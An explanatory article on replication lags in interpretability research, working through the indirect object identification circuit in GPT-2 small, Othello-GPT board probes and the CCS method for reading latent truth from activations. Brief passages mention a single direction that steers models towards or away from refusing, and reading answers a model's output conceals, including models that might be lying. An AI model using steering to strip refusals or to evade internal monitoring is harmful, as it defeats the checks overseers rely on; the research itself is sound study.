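# The time lag between interpretability findings and their replication

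## What counts as a replication, and how the delay is measured

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules lie in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they show up in its activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Researchers publish claims about these internals, such as that certain parts of a language model carry out a certain task, or that a certain pattern of activations stands for a certain concept. Such claims can be wrong, and other teams can check them. How long a check takes to arrive depends on the claim, the model and, more than one might expect, what counts as a check.

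*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two ways of working. Researchers can take a network apart, describe what each part does and then test the description, or they can start from a concept that interests them and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Results from either approach need testing, and a replication is a test by people who did not produce the original result.

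### What the claims look like

Most of the claims concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another; MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. If a stands for what a layer's attention heads add and m for what its MLP adds, the residual stream after layer L is

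h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the vector for the input token itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give this sum (leaving out a rescaling step) and point out why it matters so much: since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask what any single component contributed.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The best-known example is the induction circuit. In a text that mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an attention head in an early layer writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Lovelace" carries information about "Ada". A second head, in a later layer, matches the new "Ada" to that information and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

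To test whether those two heads really do the work, researchers use patching: they replace activations in one run of the model with activations from another run and see what changes. Suppose that a model scores 10 on a prompt where it shows the behaviour and 2 on a prompt where it does not, and that it scores 8 on the second prompt once the experimenters have patched in the two heads' activations from the first. The patch has then recovered (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 75 per cent, of the difference. (The fraction can also go above 1 or below 0, which makes it awkward to read.)

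A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers claim stands for one concept. They look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction in the residual stream was enough to move models towards or away from refusing requests. Adding a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering. Barez and colleagues note that successful steering does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A second team could find a different direction for the same concept without the first team having been wrong.

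A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs using only the activations, that may be evidence that the model represents parts of speech, but there is reason for doubt. The same reason explains why one kind of check is not enough.

### Rerun, transfer test, control test

A rerun repeats the original method on the original model. This is close to reproducibility, which the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. A transfer test applies the original method to a different model, dataset or task. It covers parts of what the Academies call replicability (the same question, new data) and generalizability (a different context). A control test checks whether the same evidence would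 appear even if the claim were false.

Rerunning an analysis is often not straightforward. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that repeated a circuit analysis by an AI research agent. The evaluator found an overlapping set of components, but the score meant to measure how well the circuit worked was 0.72 rather than the 0.66 the agent had reported, and the gap appeared in all three evaluation runs. Even a perfect rerun would prove little, because it would reproduce any errors in the original code.

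The part-of-speech probe shows how a claim can pass a rerun and then fail a control test. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model. One probe, a small neural network, tagged 97.3 per cent of words correctly. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the same set of 45 and trained the same kind of probe again. It scored 92.8 per cent. English grammar could not help with the random tags, so the probe had to memorise which tag went with each word. Most of the original 97.3 per cent could therefore have come from memorising too.

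Anyone who repeated the first experiment would get about 97.3 per cent and report success. The control doesn't change that accuracy, but it changes what the accuracy is evidence for. A simpler, linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and only 71.2 on the random ones. This gap of 26 points, compared with 4.5 for the first probe, is much better evidence that the information is in the activations. The control also reversed a ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer had a larger gap between real and random tags (31.4 against 26.0).

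Similar controls exist for the other kinds of claim. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of disabling the supposed circuit with that of disabling an equal number of randomly chosen components. For features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a popular tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Versions with parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

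Another option is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where probes, feature dictionaries and circuit searches returned plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon found signs of social emotion.

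A control test checks for only one kind of error, and the test itself can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, this made it the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The suspected cause was the control's assumption that, because the labels are random, the activations cannot contain anything that helps to predict them. Comparison with random networks also does not reveal whether several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well, as they may, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as a deeper problem than any false positive.

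### Starting and stopping the clock

The lag is the time from the first public version of a claim to the first public version of a given check. Blog posts, preprints and lab web pages all count as public versions. A check is independent if it shares no author with the original.

An invented case shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. On 1 March 2024, a laboratory announces on its web page that five attention heads in a small language model form a circuit for closing brackets. With the other heads switched off, the model still closes brackets correctly in 85 of 100 sentences. The finding interests three outside teams.

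| Kind of check | First public version | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun: same heads, same model (a student's blog post) | 22 March 2024 | 3 weeks | 84 of 100; agrees |
| Transfer test: same search in a different model (a preprint) | 1 October 2024 | 7 months | Finds a circuit, with eight heads in other layers |
| Control test: five heads picked at random, original model (a preprint) | 1 July 2025 | 16 months | 81 of 100; the evidence collapses |

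The replication delay for this claim has three possible values, depending on which check counts as the replication. The quickest check revealed the least. A reader who stopped following the work in April 2024 would have considered the circuit confirmed.

The figures also depend on other choices. If blog posts don't count, the first check took seven months. Excluding them seems too strict for a field in which so much work appears informally. Barez and colleagues, for example, colour the citations in their overview of methods by whether the work was formally published or had not gone through peer review. Measuring from formal publication would be worse. If the laboratory's conference paper came out on 1 December 2024, two of the three checks would have negative lags and the third would shrink from sixteen months to seven.

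Suppose next that the transfer test and the original announcement shared an author. The test would no longer count as independent, and the case would have no transfer test. This rule excludes a method's developers, who often know it best, but a shared author may bring along the same code and blind spots.

The lag is harder to interpret when replicators saw a draft before publication. If a laboratory sent its results to outsiders in January and both teams published on 1 March, the lag would be zero, even though the outsiders had worked for two months. Such a lag needs a note explaining that it measures how long the public waited for the replication, rather than how long the checking took.

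The public record also leaves out checks that nobody wrote up. According to the National Academies, many scientists repeat a result as the first step of a follow-on experiment and never report the repetition separately. Someone may therefore have known whether a finding replicates well before the measured lag ended.

If a claim appeared 21 months ago and nobody has checked it, we know only that its lag exceeds 21 months. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Leaving such claims out makes a field look faster at replication than it is. Suppose two claims have lags of 2 and 5 months and a third is still unchecked after 21. The two known lags average 3.5 months, which understates the delay. The average for all three can't be calculated yet, but the median is 5 months regardless of when, or whether, the third is checked.

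Censoring also distorts comparisons over time. A claim published six months ago has either been checked within six months or not been checked yet, so counting only checked claims makes checking look faster in the most recent year even if the pace hasn't changed.

### Why a failed transfer test is ambiguous

When a rerun fails, something is wrong with the original or the rerun, but a transfer test can fail even when both teams have done everything right. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) describes how Otto Loewi used frog hearts to show that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment, including his own, failed until somebody noticed that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the effect is far harder to show in summer frogs because their hearts' sensitivity is different. The failures showed that the result depended on the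 season, but they did not refute his claim about nerves.

Interpretability researchers have an extra difficulty, because it isn't obvious what "the same circuit in another model" means. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that locates two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, a tiny openly available model with six layers of four heads each. If someone retrained the model from a different random seed, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do the same job, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

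*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which circuits in two models may correspond. They may perform the same function, appear at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott regards the first as the minimum and probably the only strictly necessary one.

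He tried out two of the five, timing and position, on about the simplest component there is, the 1-back head, which directs attention from each token to the token immediately before it. His material was the Pythia family: models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, nine seeds of each, all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training he showed every model sentences from ten English stories and computed, for each head, the average share of attention that went one token back:

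R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens.

Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same point in all four sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Training curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour somewhat earlier, faster and more strongly. The position of the heads was less consistent. Even among the nine seeds of the smallest model, the heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and agreement across sizes was low. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for a harder skill, working out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Across seeds of Pythia-14M, the skill developed along much the same course, but the layer with the key heads varied.

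Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention and ran no patching experiment, so his results do not establish that these heads do the same job in every model. They do show that whether a finding appears to transfer can depend on how a team searches for it. A team that read about a 1-back head in layer 3, looked only in layer 3 of another seed and found nothing would report a failure, even if searching every layer of that model for the same behaviour, at the right stage of training, would very likely have succeeded.

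Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge. They find more support for the weak form. This suggests that exact positions and directions will transfer poorly to other models, even when the claims about them are true of the model where they were first found.

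Nosek and Errington suggest that a team sort these cases by asking, before running the test, whether a negative result would make it lose confidence in the original claim. If it would not, the study tests how far the claim extends, and a failure shows at most a limit on its scope. In the invented case, the laboratory claimed only that one small model closes brackets with those five heads. Finding eight heads in other layers of another model would count against the claim only if it covered language models in general. The relevant test of the laboratory's claim was the one with random heads.

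## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Outsiders should have been able to check this circuit quickly, because anyone can download the model and run it on an ordinary computer, and the paper linked to the code for all its experiments. Even so, an independent check took a year to appear, and a systematic test of the circuit's headline score took twenty months.

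### The claim

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small favoured the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting all the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

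To find the heads responsible, the team worked backwards from the model's output with path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one route through the model and leaves its other routes unchanged. The replacements came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer. The heads they found fell into seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example sentence |
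|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
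| Name mover heads (3) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Take over when the name movers stop working |

To the team's surprise, disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads, called backup heads, took over their function.

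If this account is right and the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should lead to more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short extra sentence about Mary before John hands over the drink, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4 per cent). They conceded that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

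They also ran three formal tests on the circuit. One, faithfulness, checks whether the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. They ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with something uninformative, in this case its average output over the three-name sentences. The logit difference dropped from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87 per cent of the original.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

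|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when the team chose K at random or removed a whole class. But when they searched for the most damaging K, adding heads one at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09. That is also 87 per cent of the original logit difference, by an unlucky coincidence, and here it is bad news.

Minimality is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in some setting, which is not a demanding standard.

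Judged on faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was better than the one the paper proposed. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the proposed circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues rejected the simpler circuit because it did worse on the easier completeness tests, although the search for damaging knockouts found large gaps in both circuits.

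### Automated search and a misleading direction

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the most laborious step. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backward through the connections between components, called edges. It replaces the signal on each edge with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's predictions barely change.

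In the IOI circuit that the paper presents, every head that ACDC recovered also belonged to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues. The algorithm tended to miss the negative name movers, which is understandable because they work against the right answer. The paper appeared in April 2023, a lag of five months, but Arthur Conmy is an author of both papers, so the check does not count as independent. It is also somewhat circular, because the paper graded ACDC against the human-found circuit, and a mismatch would have counted as an error in the algorithm rather than in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that this reference circuit, with 1,041 edges, probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

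Makelov, Lange and Nanda published an independent check in November 2023, twelve months after the original paper, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. (Nanda had given feedback on the original paper but was not an author.) They were examining a newer technique, patching along a single direction instead of replacing a component's whole output. IOI suited this purpose because the earlier analysis indicated where a true signal should be. Wang and colleagues had claimed that the S-inhibition heads mainly send the name movers a signal about which position to avoid, the first name's or the second's. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a direction that carried this signal.

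The optimiser found a direction in the layer 8 MLP, although that MLP plays no significant part in the circuit. Patching along this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference. Patching the entire MLP removed none of it, and the model did slightly better. This is odd because the direction is part of the MLP, and the paper uses a toy network to explain how it can happen.

The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The second value is always 0, so the output is x. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1), because the runs differ by 4 in the first value and the patch splits that difference between the two. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network stored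 x along that direction. But the patch changed only the first value, which has no effect on the output, and the second, which is normally constant.

A real MLP has room for this because, in GPT-2 small, the matrix that produces an MLP's output ignores at least 2,304 of its 3,072 input dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part of their direction, its effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. They also patched along a direction in the residual stream, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. This removed 140.7 per cent of the logit difference, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. After a similar correction, it still removed 127.5 per cent. The control exposed a false positive in the technique, but it supported Wang and colleagues' account of where the position signal is.

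### The same algorithm in other models

None of this showed whether other models solve the task in the same way. Wang and colleagues had taken a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where some of the important heads did not attend to the two names, but they did not investigate further. A proper transfer test came in July 2024, twenty months after their paper, when Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a model family whose developers released 154 snapshots from each model's training. Trott later tracked 1-back heads in the same family.

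Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model by following the original analysis. They then measured how much each step of the algorithm mattered at many training snapshots and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. The scores were above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50 per cent for the earlier steps. They stayed steady through training once the circuit had formed.

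Individual heads were much less stable. One head in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model began moving names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads compensated and the model could still do the task. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the counterparts of the negative name movers in Pythia help with the task by suppressing the wrong name. The smallest model that learned the task did so without duplicate token heads.

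This is good evidence for the general algorithm, though all the models came from one family and shared their training data. The researchers were also looking for the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described. If a Pythia model partly relied on a quite different method, that method would appear only as the part of the effect that those heads did not explain, and for some steps that part was considerable.

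### One circuit, many scores

In the same month, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the 87 per cent figure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They chose the IOI circuit because it was the most studied circuit in any language model. They kept the circuit fixed and varied how they measured it.

Suppose that the circuit's heads give "Mary" a lead of 3.0 over "John" and that a single head outside the circuit adds 1.0, so the full model's logit difference is 4.0. The outside head adds 0.6 of that 1.0 in any sentence about people, and the other 0.4 depends on this particular sentence. The circuit's score then depends on what replaces the outside head's output.

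| Replacement for the outside head's contribution of 1.0 | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (zero ablation) | 3.0 | 75% |
| Its average over similar sentences, 0.6 (mean ablation) | 3.6 | 90% |
| Its value on one other sentence, −0.4 (resample ablation) | 2.6 | 65% |

Every row uses the same model and circuit. In a simple sum like this, the average score from resampling many sentences would equal the mean-ablation score. In a real network it may not, because later layers do not respond in proportion to their inputs.

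The right score depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the general preference for "Mary", so the circuit doesn't have to explain it, as it would under zero ablation. According to Miller and colleagues, zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one that only has to pick the right name.

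The circuit's score can also depend on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

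The other variations also changed the score. Resample ablation lowered it, and so did ablating heads at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Computing the averages from a larger set of sentences raised it. The most awkward result came from the setting closest to the original hypothesis. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the specified positions and with mean ablation, the median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

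The score also varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of per cent on some. Part of the circuit's good average therefore came from errors that cancelled out. Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive.

The choice of ablation helps to determine which circuit is correct, so a better search could not settle the matter. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known because other researchers had compiled it from a known program. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection is correctly judged unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

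### Does circuit discovery recover mechanisms?

In April 2025, when *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a benchmark for interpretability methods, the measures were still largely unstandardised. Mueller and colleagues pointed out that researchers used "faithfulness" to mean both how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the model, including the model's faults. The negative name movers belong in the circuit only in the second sense. The benchmark therefore scores the two separately, and across circuits of many sizes.

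Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* about whether a high score identifies a mechanism at all. They ran an automated search on two unrelated tasks at once, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task alone. Yet the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search had combined two mechanisms, which the combined circuit's scores did not show.

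Rai and colleagues wrote variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task, such as one with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of the seven pairs they compared in GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one didn't transfer at all. One-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other. The circuits also came from an automated method rather than from Wang and colleagues, whose evidence covered only their 15 templates. Still, "the IOI circuit" now seems to describe how GPT-2 small handles certain sentences, not the task in general.

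Geng, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the published circuit in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), 47 months after the claim. They made variants of the same size by replacing between one connection and three quarters of the circuit's connections with connections from outside it. They then compared circuits in pairs to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. In pairs that included the published circuit, the circuit that was worse at reproducing the answers got the higher score 33.9 per cent of the time under mean ablation and 4.4 per cent under resampling. Some of this difference may arise because they also used resampling to measure the answers.

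The published circuit itself held up well. It gave the same answer as the full model on 99 per cent of new prompts, and altered circuits generally did worse the more connections had changed, a comparison similar to the random-heads control in the bracket example. However, matching the model's answers is easier than matching its logit difference, because the logit for "Mary" only has to be higher than the logit for "John", by any margin.

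The broad algorithm has held up: GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other one, and the Pythia models do much the same. The circuit's exact boundary has not held up, because the circuit failed the hardest completeness test in the original paper and different measurement methods select different edges. Even its size depends on how edges are counted, with Conmy and colleagues counting 1,041 and Geng and colleagues 963. The 87 per cent figure is correct under one measurement procedure and should be reported with a description of that procedure.

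### Why the controls took so long

Cost and access explain little of the delay. Changing the order of averaging requires a different calculation but no new experiment, and resampling required only a modest change to the public code. Within weeks of the IOI circuit's publication, an outsider could have found much of what Miller and colleagues later reported about it.

One likely reason is that the circuit appeared to have had its controls already. Few interpretability papers tested their own claims as hard as this one, or reported a failure as plainly. Another is that researchers soon had more use for the circuit as a standard than as a hypothesis. Conmy and colleagues graded an algorithm against it, Makelov and colleagues tried out a patching technique on it, and Tigges and colleagues used its classes as a guide to other models. When a new method fails to find a circuit that everyone treats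 as the right answer, the natural suspect is the method. (The answer is by now so familiar that it may be a poor test for AI agents that rerun circuit studies: *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which wrongly credits it to Anthropic.)

The problem with the score was also hard to see from a single paper. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies, the latest from December 2023, and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. Before there were several circuits to compare, mean ablation of heads could seem like the obvious method rather than one of many. Testing edges also required better software, and the team wrote a library that ran much faster than the existing ACDC code.

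Computing requirements matter most for the completeness test. Treating each of the 26 heads as a single unit still leaves about 67 million possible sets to remove, so a full test is impractical even on a model this small. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom use the test because it is complex and computationally demanding, and did not run it on their own circuits.

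## Two probing claims: the board inside Othello-GPT and truth without labels

Probes are easier to check than circuits. Once a team has a model's activations, training another small classifier on them takes little computing, and nobody has to settle which connections belong to a circuit. The disagreements are over what a probe's accuracy means, since the network may not use the property that the probe reads, and the probe may have computed part of that property itself.

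Two well-known probing claims appeared in October and December 2022, and outside researchers published checks of both in March 2023. The checks simplified the earlier claim, about a network that plays the board game Othello, and strengthened the evidence for it. The later claim was about a method for finding which statements a language model represents as true. The checks confirmed the method's accuracy but undermined the explanation for it.

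### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, with one token for each square, and not the rules or a picture of the board.

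After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When the team retrained it without the quarter of all possible games that open on square C5, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong. They concluded that any representation of the board in the network did not have a simple linear form.

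They also tested whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped, and repeated this at each later layer. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This was much stronger evidence that the network used the board state than the probe's accuracy alone. It also made the nonlinear result harder to dismiss, which mattered because many interpretability methods are based on the assumption that networks represent features as directions.

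### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda posted a different answer in March 2023, five months after the original paper. Li and colleagues had released their trained network. According to the project page *othello gpt probing*, Nanda had released a version of it for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers, by 13 February. The main experiments then took him one weekend.

He labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether it was black or white. In September, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave a fuller account, with accuracies for both ways of labelling the board.

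| Probe and labels | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not reported | 99.6% |

(The middle column converts the original error rates. The two teams' figures for the same kind of linear probe differ by more than four points, so small gaps between the columns mean little.)

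A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations contain a number m for each square, which is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. Suppose they also contain a number t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| To move | Disc | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
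| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes a score am + bt + c and classifies a disc as black if the score is positive. The scores for the two black discs are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The scores for the two white discs also add up to 2c. Getting all four cases right would require 2c to be positive for the black discs and not positive for the white ones, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can get all four right because it can compute m times t, which is +1 exactly when a disc is black.

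So the nonlinear probe had probably done a small calculation that the researchers credited to the network. This is a milder version of the problem Hewitt and Liang found with their part-of-speech probe. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are more natural categories for this network, because it predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

The new labels also made it easier to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer instead of adjusting activations step by step. In 1,000 test positions, they counted the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal ones it missed. Compared with the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without any edit, 0.12 with the original editing method, and 0.10 with the added vector.

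The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From around the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

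Nanda's follow-up was a control test of the claim that the board is stored nonlinearly. It showed that linear probes for black and white would fail even if the board were stored linearly. The lag depends on whether we count the March post, five months after the original paper, or the September paper, eleven months after it. The March post was independent, since Nanda wrote it alone, but the September paper was not, because Martin Wattenberg is an author of both it and the original. The workshop that published the September paper took place in December, fourteen months after the original claim.

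Later papers tested the claim on other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, published in October 2023, a year after the original claim, reports 99.5 per cent accuracy for linear "mine" and "yours" probes on other Othello networks. The probes even worked on a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) followed in March 2025, 29 months after the original claim. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples and found that the models had learned similar board features. Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, so these results do not show how much of the real world an ordinary language model represents.

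### Truth without labels

A language model can output something false even when its activations contain the right answer, for instance when it repeats a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to read the answer from the activations without training on correct answers. Such a method could help with questions that people cannot answer.

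Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the activations for both. They then subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word. A linear probe converts each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

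[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, rewards the probe when the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation add up to 1. That term alone would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards 0. The consistency term is still needed because the confidence term alone would allow the probe to call both the statement and its negation false.

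| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

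"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with correct labels.

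In the most striking test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model's activations seem to have encoded correct answers that its output did not give. But according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues said they had not tested CCS on models that were actively lying.

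Besides reporting the accuracy, Burns and colleagues argued that minimising this loss should find truth rather than something else, because truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy. Most of the criticism focused on this argument.

### A year of objections

The first objection appeared within weeks. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Huben with suggesting in December 2022, without running an experiment, that a language model might contain many truth-like features because it can play many roles. In March 2023, three months after the original claim, Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger built several different probes that all had a low loss and high accuracy, so the loss did not single out one direction.

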